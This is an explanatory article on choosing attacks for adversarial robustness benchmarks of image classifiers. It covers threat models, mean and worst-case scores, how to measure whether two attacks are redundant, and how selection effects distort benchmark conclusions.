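# Choosing the attacks for a robustness benchmark: correlation among attacks and the effect of leaving some out

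## What an attack suite measures

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test of how often a machine-learning model still gives the right answer when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Most of these benchmarks test image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection, and worked out whether raising or lowering each number in the image would push the network towards error. They then shifted every number by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. GoogLeNet had classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence, but it classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018).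 A person sees no difference between the two pictures. The shift was about as large as the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of many small changes adding up. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε*mn*. This change grows with *n*, so it can be large even when ε is small, because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels.

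An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model make a mistake. The definition doesn't require the change to be invisible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, and some attacks leave marks that anyone can see.

### Threat models, accuracy and training

An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example within stated limits. Against a language model, it searches over prompts. The limits come from a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much (the distortion size, usually written ε), and with what knowledge of the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace the picture.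 *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that attack success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under an attack. Researchers would ideally measure the share it gets right under every permitted change, but according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), computing this exactly is generally intractable. They use adversarial accuracy instead, which is an upper bound on that share. A weak attack gives a loose bound and makes the model look more robust than it is, so adversarial accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model.

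The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters, *L* the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) and *S* the set of changes that the threat model permits. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. An early version of this training by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on attacked images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

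### Why L-infinity became the baseline

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Most threat models for images limit δ, the list of changes to those numbers, and three limits are common. The sizes below are for CIFAR-10 and come from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019).

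- **L-infinity** caps the largest single change: max |δᵢ| ≤ 0.03. All 3,072 numbers may move at once, each by a little under 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary file.
- **L2** caps the square root of the summed squares: √(Σδᵢ²) ≤ 0.5. The attacker can spend all of it on one number and move that by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every number by about 2 steps.
- **L1** caps the plain sum: Σ|δᵢ| ≤ 12. That pays for twelve numbers swinging from one end of their range to the other while the rest stay put, or for all of them moving by about one step.

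An L-infinity attack tends to add a faint texture to the whole image, while an L1 attack can add a few harsh specks. Attacks that share a limit or a search method form an attack family.

Accuracy under an L-infinity attack, which limits how much each number in an image can change, became the usual baseline for new benchmarks. The choice had more to do with convenience and history than with attackers. Goodfellow and colleagues had a principled argument for the limit. Image files discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every individual change is smaller than that. The limit is also easy to enforce, because a program can clip each number separately. Mądry and colleagues then concentrated on L-infinity and supplied a strong attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small harmful steps and pulls the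 image back inside the limit after each one. They also released trained networks that resisted this attack, and Croce and colleagues report that by 2020 testing new L-infinity attacks on those networks had become common practice.

*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the L-infinity leaderboard of RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues run, and 20 on its L2 leaderboard. Most of the earlier models available for comparison were therefore measured under L-infinity. This is a good reason to use it as a baseline, but it isn't evidence of what real attackers do. Carlini and colleagues call such norm limits "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. They still defend work on them, arguing that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

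### From candidate pool to one number

An evaluator who wants to use more than one attack begins with a candidate pool, which is all the attacks that the benchmark could include. The evaluator picks an attack suite from the pool and computes a score from the results under that suite. For example, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) chose eight of nineteen attacks for ImageNet-UA and averaged the results under those eight to get one score.

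It is reasonable to run only some of the available attacks, because attacks take computing time and some add very little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and the older Basic Iterative Method, which are almost the same except for PGD's random first step; running both is less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack.

Two scores are in common use. Suppose the suite has *k* attacks and the test set *n* inputs, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets input *i* right under attack *j*, and 0 if it does not. The mean score averages the adversarial accuracies:

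$$M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{ij}\right)$$

The worst-case score counts an input as safe only if every attack in the suite fails on it:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j} c_{ij}$$

*W* can never exceed *M*. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the same two measures as error rates. They think the average shows most clearly how robustness to one kind of change trades off against robustness to another, but that the worst case is the more natural measure for security, since an attacker will use whatever works on the input at hand. RobustBench measures the worst case within a single threat model by running four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that survived the previous ones.

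The results of Maini and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how far the two scores can diverge. Each mean in this table is the unweighted average of the three accuracies.

| Network | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Mean score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L-infinity | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 36.0% | 3.7% |
| Trained against L1 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
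| Trained on the most damaging of the three attacks | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| ABS (an earlier design) | 8% | 80% | 78% | 55.3% | 8% |

The last two networks have nearly the same mean, but their worst-case scores differ by 34 points. Maini and colleagues took the ABS figures from earlier work with somewhat different distortion sizes, which makes the comparison rough but doesn't account for a gap that large. The third row's worst-case score is also well below its lowest single accuracy, because different attacks break different inputs. The column totals therefore don't determine *W*.

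Changing the suite also affects the two scores differently. Adding a near-copy of an existing attack hardly changes the worst-case score *W*, but it gives that kind of attack double weight in the mean score *M*. Removing an attack can only raise *W* or leave it unchanged, whereas *M* may rise or fall. Removing a true duplicate leaves *W* unchanged but still changes *M*, because each remaining attack counts for more.

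### Correlation across models

Evaluators usually judge whether two attacks duplicate each other by a score correlation: they test a set of models under both and ask whether the models that do well under one do well under the other. For models *i* with accuracies *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ under the two attacks, and averages ā and b̄, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

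It runs from −1 to 1. Here are five invented models under three invented attacks, with A as the baseline.

| Model | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 55% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 55% |
| Average | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Correlation with A | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

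Attack B does exactly twice the damage of A to every model, so a model that loses 10 points under A loses 20 under B, and one that loses 30 loses 60. The two attacks are still perfectly correlated. The deviations from the average are 10, 5, 0, −5, −10 under A and 20, 10, 0, −10, −20 under B, so the numerator of the correlation formula is 500 and the denominator is √(250 × 1,000), also 500. The formula subtracts each attack's average and divides by its spread, which removes all information about how much harm the attack does. Under attack C, by contrast, the five models lose as much on average as under A, but knowing a model's result under A does not help predict its result under C.

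Real data can come close to the pattern of A and B in the toy table. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists accuracies for ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench under PGD and under AutoAttack, RobustBench's four-attack sequence, with the same L-infinity limit. Across eleven of these classifiers, the correlation between the two accuracies is about 0.97. Accuracy is lower under AutoAttack for all eleven, by 2.3 to 6.0 points. In one case, a model that leads another by 2.4 points under PGD trails it by 0.7 under AutoAttack.

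### Three claims about a new benchmark

People who publish a new attack suite generally want to show that it adds something to the baseline, but they may mean different things by "adds something".

To show that one attack is harder than another, evaluators compare the same models' accuracy under each. But that accuracy depends on the distortion limit, ε, which the evaluator chooses. Almost any attack can make accuracy very low if ε is large enough. With an L-infinity limit of 0.5, as Carlini and colleagues observe, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. The evaluator therefore needs an independent reason for the distortion sizes used, such as that people can still recognise the pictures, and preferably results at several sizes. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) warns that too narrow a range of sizes can reverse the conclusions.

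They may mean that it ranks models differently. The evidence for this is a low correlation or a change of order across a reasonably varied set of models, regardless of the score levels. In the first two rows of the MNIST table, the network that wins easily under L-infinity loses by as wide a margin under L1. By contrast, OpenAI found that L-infinity and L2 tests give very similar information about robustness, which would make one of them a candidate for dropping.

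Or they may mean that the suite represents the attacks a deployed model will meet. Establishing this requires evidence about who the attackers are, what they can alter, which methods they use and how often, and a table of accuracies cannot supply it. OpenAI mentions fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers as threats that defences against a single known distortion may miss, and *Position Paper* (2024) argues more generally that no single attack type can at present model the space of possible changes. Those are good reasons to want a broad pool of attacks, but they don't settle how much each attack should count. A plain mean score gives every attack the same weight, however often attackers use it.

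In the toy table, column B supports the claim of hardness, and column C supports the claim of a different ranking. Neither column is evidence that anyone would use the attack.

The claim about ranking is the most sensitive to the choice of suite. Suppose an evaluator starts with B and C as the suite and A as the baseline. The mean score over B and C correlates with A at 0.89, so the new benchmark seems closely related to the old one. The evaluator then drops B to save computing time, because B correlates perfectly with A and so adds no new information. The remaining suite, C alone, has zero correlation with A, and the benchmark now seems to measure something else. The models and attacks haven't changed, so the drop in correlation is a selection effect, a change in a measured result caused by how somebody chose the attacks. The reason for dropping B was still sensible as far as it went, which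 raises the question of when leaving out an attack that resembles the baseline is a sound way to save computing time and when it creates the apparent difference.

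## How to measure whether two attacks affect models alike

Attack B looked redundant in the toy table because its scores correlated perfectly with the baseline across five models. Score correlation is the usual way to measure how alike two attacks are, but an evaluator can also train a model to resist one attack and test whether it resists the other. A third way is to take the test inputs on which one attack succeeds and measure the share on which the other also succeeds. The three measures can give different results for the same pair of attacks.

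### Score correlation and UAR

The first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the paper that later introduced ImageNet-UA, was published by Kang, Sun and colleagues in August 2019 and compared ten kinds of distortion. Three were the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and three more put the same limits on changes to the numbers a JPEG file stores. The other four were Elastic, which warps the image, and Fog, Snow and Gabor, which add fog, snowflakes and patterned noise. The models all used ResNet-50, a standard network design, and the pictures came from ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes. With 87 adversarially trained models and 87 attack settings (each one attack at one distortion size), the full grid has 7,569 accuracies.

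Raw accuracies are awkward to compare across attacks, because a distortion size of 8 means one thing for L-infinity and another for Fog. Kang and colleagues therefore defined a score called UAR, for Unforeseen Attack Robustness. It compares a model with models that somebody trained against the very attack in question. For an attack *A* and a model *M*,

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

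Acc is the model's accuracy under attack *A* at distortion size εₖ. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that a network of a fixed design reaches at the same distortion size after adversarial training against *A*. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one trained against *A*.

The first row below gives the ATA values that Kang and colleagues report for L-infinity on CIFAR-10. The second row gives values for an invented model.

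| L-infinity distortion size (out of 255) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 91.0 | 87.8 | 81.6 | 71.3 | 46.5 | 23.1 | 401.3 |
| Invented model's accuracy | 85 | 78 | 66 | 48 | 20 | 4 | 301 |

The model's UAR is 100 × 301/401.3, or 75.0.

The result depends on the six sizes, so Kang and colleagues calibrated them. A later version of their paper gives the full procedure. The smallest candidate is the largest size at which an adversarially trained model still does about as well as a normal model does on clean pictures, which for ImageNet-100 meant within 3 points of 87%. The largest candidate is the smallest size that either pushes an adversarially trained model's accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. Between the two, the size doubles at each step, which for Gabor gave ten candidates from 6.25 to 3,200. From these they kept the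 six whose ATA values were closest to the six values for L-infinity. They calibrated on adversarially trained models because, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, an attack with a large distortion budget uses all of it only against a strong defence.

Dividing by ATA makes scores under different attacks comparable enough to average. It does not change the correlation between two attacks, because it divides every model's score under a given attack by the same number. The choice of the six sizes does affect the correlation.

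The scores formed two highly correlated clusters, one containing the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks and the other containing Fog, Gabor and Snow. The second cluster makes some sense, since all three attacks cover parts of the picture. Elastic and Fog correlated weakly with the L-norm attacks and with each other, so Kang and colleagues proposed both for a more varied suite. The L1 and L2 versions of the JPEG attack behaved so similarly that the main analysis left out the L1 version.

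*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) found further signs that warping attacks affect models differently from other attacks. The study tested 16 hardened CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at twenty strengths each, 2,880 evaluations in all, and scored them with a measure similar to UAR. This measure, the competitiveness ratio, divides a model's accuracy by the specialist's at each strength before averaging the ratios. It therefore gives more weight to large distortions, where even specialists do badly. The invented model above would get 65.1 instead of 75.0. The two attacks that move pixels, Elastic and StAdv, were the hardest to resist. The best model against Elastic scored only 38.5 and ranked seventh on the overall average, and the best against StAdv scored 50.4 and ranked sixth, so the rankings under these attacks did not follow the overall ranking.

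### Seven defences per correlation

Kang and colleagues computed their correlations on held-out defences, meaning models trained against neither attack in the pair. This is sensible because a model does unusually well against the attack it trained on, but it left only seven of the 87 trained models for each correlation.

Seven is very few. The usual way to see how few is the Fisher transformation, which turns a correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose sampling error is roughly normal:

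$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a measured correlation of 0.8 over seven models the steps are as follows.

1. Transform the correlation: *z* = ½ ln(1.8/0.2) = ½ ln 9 = 1.099.
2. Find the standard error: 1/√(7 − 3) = 0.5.
3. Take 1.96 standard errors either side, which gives a range for *z* from 0.119 to 2.079.
4. Transform both ends back with *r* = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1), which gives 0.12 and 0.97.

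With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.97, so the two attacks could be near-duplicates or have almost nothing in common. A measured 0.3 has an interval from −0.59 to 0.86, which overlaps most of the interval for 0.8. With 28 models, the interval around 0.8 would shrink to between 0.61 and 0.90. The correlation of 0.97 between PGD and AutoAttack across eleven ImageNet classifiers is fairly secure, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.99.

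The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws from a wider population, but the seven defences shared one architecture and one training recipe. Kang and colleagues repeated part of the grid with new random seeds, and repeated the evaluation with 50 attack steps instead of 200. The accuracies hardly changed either time. That rules out random variation between training runs as a source of noise, but rerunning the same seven defences cannot show how an eighth would have performed. The clusters are plausible on other grounds, and a whole block of high correlations is better evidence than a single one. The individual correlations are much weaker evidence, and an evaluator who picks attacks because their correlations are low will be relying on values that are partly noise.

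### Transfer through training

In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) proposed a measure that needs only three models for each pair of corruptions. They studied common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, which degrade pictures without anyone intending harm. They say two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a model more robust to the other.

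They take three untrained networks with the same architecture. One trains on clean pictures only (the standard model), one on pictures of which half carry corruption *c*₁, and one on pictures of which half carry *c*₂. All three then face a clean test set, a test set with *c*₁ and a test set with *c*₂. A model's robustness score for a corruption is its accuracy on the corrupted test set divided by its accuracy on the clean one, *R* = *A*ᶜ/*A*ᶜˡᵉᵃⁿ. Writing *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the models trained on *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *s* for the standard model, the overlapping score is

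$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the one being tested. In the following invented example, *c*₁ is blur and *c*₂ is noise.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under blur | Under noise | *R* for blur | *R* for noise |
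|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 40% | 32% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Trained on blur | 80% | 72% | 48% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained on noise | 80% | 56% | 72% | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Training on noise raises robustness to noise by 0.50, while training on blur raises it by 0.20, or 40% as much. Training on blur raises robustness to blur by 0.40, while training on noise raises it by 0.20, or 50% as much. The overlapping score is the average of 40% and 50%, or 0.45.

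The average and the floor at zero both discard information. If training on *c*₁ gave full protection against *c*₂ while training on *c*₂ gave none against *c*₁, the score would be 0.5, the same as if training on each gave half protection against the other. If training on each corruption made the model worse at the other, the score would be 0, the same as for two unrelated corruptions.

Laugros and colleagues used the score to examine ImageNet-C, a benchmark of fifteen corruptions. Scoring every pair of corruptions for two architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, required training thirty models and took two weeks on a single GPU. The overlaps were very similar for the two architectures. The corruptions that damage texture (the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped significantly, so an average over all fifteen corruptions gives texture damage a great deal of weight.

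To check whether this had affected published models, they split the benchmark into the eight corruptions that contributed most to the overlaps (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the remaining seven. They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and four published models with a reputation for robustness on ImageNet-C. The figures are error rates relative to those of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better.

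| Model | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| Augmix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

The four models gained 10 to 22 points on the overlapping corruptions and 5 to 10 points on the rest. Laugros and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmark's imbalance, since developers judged their work on ImageNet-C, which rewarded progress on blur and noise. The ordinary model started with slightly more error on the first group, but that doesn't explain the gap, which remains if one counts the gains as percentages of the starting error. Texture damage could also be easier to train against, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

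The last two columns cover corruptions that are not in ImageNet-C. Laugros and colleagues tried candidates such as rain and image shear, and found two, border and obstruction, whose overlapping score with all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions was zero. Border paints over the edge of the picture to a depth of 10 to 45 pixels, and obstruction paints over a square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels. Three of the four robust models did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both, and DeepAugment, the best on ImageNet-C, did worst. Across the five models, the errors on the eight overlapping corruptions and the errors on obstruction have a score correlation of −0.72. With so few models the interval runs from −0.98 to 0.44, but the best estimate is well below the overlapping score of zero.

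The ImageNet-C corruptions are random and were not optimised against a model. A corruption and an attack can affect models very differently even when they look alike. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, optimised snowflakes did more damage than heavy random snowfall, although they were fainter. Adversarial training on larger JPEG attacks made models more robust to those attacks but less robust to ordinary JPEG compression. We therefore can't infer which attacks overlap from the overlaps in ImageNet-C.

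The formula works equally well for attacks if adversarial training replaces training on corrupted pictures. Tramèr and Boneh report the accuracies needed for MNIST, where they trained a separate network against each of three attacks.

| MNIST network | No attack | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained against L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
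| Trained against L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| Trained against L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

On MNIST, the overlapping score is 0.75 for L1 and L2, 0.02 for L-infinity and L2, and 0 for L-infinity and L1. Yet all three attacks formed one tight cluster in the correlations on ImageNet-100. Part of the disagreement must come from the data, since MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and a network can resist small changes in brightness by a trick that is useless on photographs. The measures also differ because the correlations came from models trained against other attacks, such as Fog or Elastic. Such a model may well resist L-infinity and L1 to a similar degree, even if training against L-infinity doesn't protect a model from L1.

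### Overlap on individual inputs

Neither measure so far looks at which inputs an attack breaks. For one model, take the inputs that it gets right when nobody attacks it, and let *c*ᵢₐ and *c*ᵢᵦ be 1 if it still gets input *i* right under attacks A and B, and 0 if not. The share of A's successes that B would also have achieved is

$$\text{overlap of B with A} = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_{iA})(1-c_{iB})}{\sum_i (1-c_{iA})}$$

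The measure can change when the two attacks are swapped, because a strong attack may break everything a weak one breaks, while the weak one breaks only a fraction of what the strong one does.

Even when the scores are highly correlated, this overlap can be almost any size. The table below uses invented data for four models, each tested on 100 inputs and correct on all of them without an attack.

| Model | Broken by A | Broken by B | Broken by both | Overlap of B with A | Safe from A | Safe from A and B |
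|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 10% | 90 | 79 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 3 | 15% | 80 | 61 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 20% | 70 | 44 |
| 4 | 40 | 42 | 8 | 20% | 60 | 26 |

Attack B breaks two more inputs than attack A in every model, so the correlation between their counts is 1.00. But the two attacks mostly break different inputs. In model 4 they share 8, compared with about 17 if the attacks were independent. An evaluator who dropped B as a duplicate would keep the ranking of the models but get the worst-case scores wrong by 11 points for model 1 and 34 points for model 4. For a benchmark that reports a worst-case score, whether an attack is redundant depends on whether other attacks break the same inputs.

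Papers rarely publish results for each input, but a reader can calculate how much two attacks overlap from the accuracy with no attack, under each attack, and when the attacker can use either. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on L-infinity and L1 attacks, using the more damaging one for each picture. The network got 91.2% of pictures right with no attack, 65.7% under L-infinity, 62.5% under L1, and 61.1% when the attacker could use either. L-infinity therefore caused additional errors on 25.5% of the pictures, L1 on 28.7%, and at least one of them on 30.1%. Both succeeded on 25.5 + 28.7 − 30.1 = 24.1% of the pictures, so L1 succeeded on about 94% of the pictures that L-infinity did. If the attacks had been independent, that figure would have been about 31%.

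Two attacks can break many of the same inputs even when they have little in common. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against L-infinity noise and against small rotations and shifts of the digit. Its accuracy was 98.9% with no attack, 89.6% under noise, 85.6% under rotation and shifting, and 83.8% when either attack could be used on each digit. Rotation and shifting broke about 81% of the digits that noise broke, compared with the 13% expected if the attacks were independent. This is probably because some digits, such as a badly written 4, are easy to break with almost any attack. Tramèr and Boneh observe that, for most inputs, their networks were robust either to every kind of change or to none, and they suggest that some inputs are inherently easier to classify robustly. High overlap can therefore mean that two attacks exploit the same weakness, or only that both succeed on the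 inputs that are easiest to break. Low overlap is easier to interpret, because it shows directly that dropping an attack would hide failures.

### When resistance to one attack costs resistance to another

Some pairs of attacks are negatively related, which puts them below the scale from unrelated to identical that all three measures suggest. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for one simple task, a model can become more robust to L-infinity changes only by becoming less robust to L1 changes, and vice versa.

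In this task the label *y* is +1 or −1, and the input has one strong feature and *d* weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with some high probability. Each weak feature is a random number with mean *y*η and variance 1. Although η is tiny, the weak features together are informative. An L-infinity attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can make the weak features point to the wrong label, but the change is too small to flip the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can instead flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 and leave the weak ones unchanged.

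An input with label +1 after the L-infinity change has the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the L1 change. In both, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. No classifier can tell them apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, and every classifier's accuracies under the two changes add up to 1. For example, a classifier that uses only a 90% reliable strong feature gets 90% under L-infinity and 10% under L1. Across any set of models whose scores differ, the correlation between scores under the two changes would be −1. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for L-infinity changes and rotations.

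They call such pairs mutually exclusive and note that real data is far more complicated than this task. The conflict was mild on CIFAR-10. Their network trained on both attacks reached 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either one, compared with an upper limit of 66.2% based on the best accuracies of separate networks.

Larger conflicts appear when models are trained against one attack at high strength or for a long time. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on ImageNet-100. Training against strong Elastic attacks generally made models better at resisting strong Elastic attacks and worse at resisting all the other types. Dai and colleagues saw something similar as they trained networks for longer to resist changes that look small to people. Average robustness across the nine attack types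 generally rose, but worst-case robustness fell, and they traced the fall to Elastic alone.

The next table uses UAR scores that Kang and colleagues reported in a later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained six networks against L-infinity attacks and six against L2 attacks, doubling the distortion size from one network to the next in each set.

| Training distortion | L-infinity-trained: UAR against L-infinity | L-infinity-trained: UAR against L2 | L2-trained: UAR against L-infinity | L2-trained: UAR against L2 |
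|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 46.4 | 54.2 | 38.0 | 49.4 |
| ×2 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| ×4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| ×8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 82.0 |
| ×16 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 79.6 | 88.5 |
| ×32 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 80.4 | 87.7 |

An undefended network scores 7.3 against L-infinity and 17.2 against L2. Light training against L-infinity helps against both attacks. Beyond the third row, stronger training at first raises resistance to L-infinity further, but it lowers resistance to L2, until the L2 score has lost 32 of its 74 points. Some of that loss comes from a general decline, since accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 83.9% to 70.8%. But training against L2 shows no such pattern, even though it lowered clean accuracy further, to 68.3%. So transfer between two attacks can be positive at one strength of training and negative at another, and it can depend on which attack is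 used for training.

### What shifts the figures

The table also shows how much a correlation depends on which models are included. The correlation between scores against L-infinity and L2 attacks is 0.999 across the six L2-trained networks, −0.07 across the six L-infinity-trained ones, and 0.67 across all twelve plus the undefended network. The attacks, images and architecture are the same in all three cases. An evaluator could therefore cite a correlation to support calling L2 either a duplicate of the baseline or an independent test.

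Testing a wide range of models tends to raise the correlation between attacks, because weak models do badly under all of them and strong models do well. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared the success rate of AutoAttack with those of 14 black-box attacks, which work without access to the model's internals. Across defended ImageNet models, the success rates fell together, but this relation disappeared among the four most robust models. The model that resisted AutoAttack best did worse against the black-box attacks than the other top models. It combines a robust network with a standard one, and black-box attackers usually prepare their attacks on a substitute model that resembles a standard network. A correlation computed over all the models would not have revealed this difference, and benchmarks usually need to distinguish among the most robust models.

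Distortion size matters for a similar reason. At very small sizes every attack leaves accuracy close to its clean level, so any two attacks will correlate because some models are better classifiers than others. At larger sizes the attacks can affect models differently. Kang and colleagues show a network trained against L2 that seems to resist Elastic well at small sizes but fails at large ones. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlated 106 other benchmarks with accuracy under attack at three distortion sizes, and some of the correlations changed significantly from one size to the next. To show the effect of choosing sizes badly, Kang and colleagues restricted the results of their earlier paper on transfer to mismatched ranges of sizes, which made the L1 and Elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results. They therefore relied only on findings that would hold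 under any rescaling of the sizes. The harm done by Elastic training is one such finding, because it appeared against every other type of attack.

If the sizes are too large, many scores end up at or near zero, and a high correlation is then weak evidence that two attacks affect models alike. Suppose six undefended models score 0 under both attacks, and one hardened model scores 60 under the first and 45 under the second. The correlation is exactly 1, but it effectively depends on the hardened model alone, because the other six share a single point and a straight line always fits two distinct points.

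*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities at once, had this problem when it replaced its usual robustness test with AutoAttack. Nearly all the models' scores collapsed, with the mean falling from 0.2 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The few adversarially trained models, with accuracies of 0.6 to 0.7, were therefore far from the rest and took the top five places in the overall ranking. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.64. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but it can't recover an order among models that all score zero.

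Near-zero scores can also lower a Pearson correlation. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) tested whether attacks that take little compute can predict the success of a compute-heavy set of attacks on language models. The attack that took the least compute was to send the model the harmful request directly. It hardly ever worked on several of the models, and its Pearson correlation with the compute-heavy set was only 0.62, lower than for the other low-compute methods. Its rank correlations were at least as high as theirs, so direct requests ranked the models usefully even though the relationship wasn't linear.

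The last source of error is an attack that fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained MNIST network kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 attacks by PGD, compared with 74.7% for their L2-trained network. Under the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy was 14.0%. It had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold of about 0.3. An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.3 can rarely push a black pixel over that threshold. An L2 attacker can, but PGD can miss these changes because of gradient masking. PGD uses gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, and below the threshold a tiny change has no effect.

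Using only one attack for a norm can make two attacks look far more alike than they are. With PGD as the only L2 attack, the overlapping score of L-infinity and L2 on MNIST would have been 0.53. Including the Boundary Attack and a third method lowers it to the 0.02 given above. Correlations can mislead in the same way, since two attacks that both follow gradients will both fail on a model that masks its gradients, and the model will seem robust to each.

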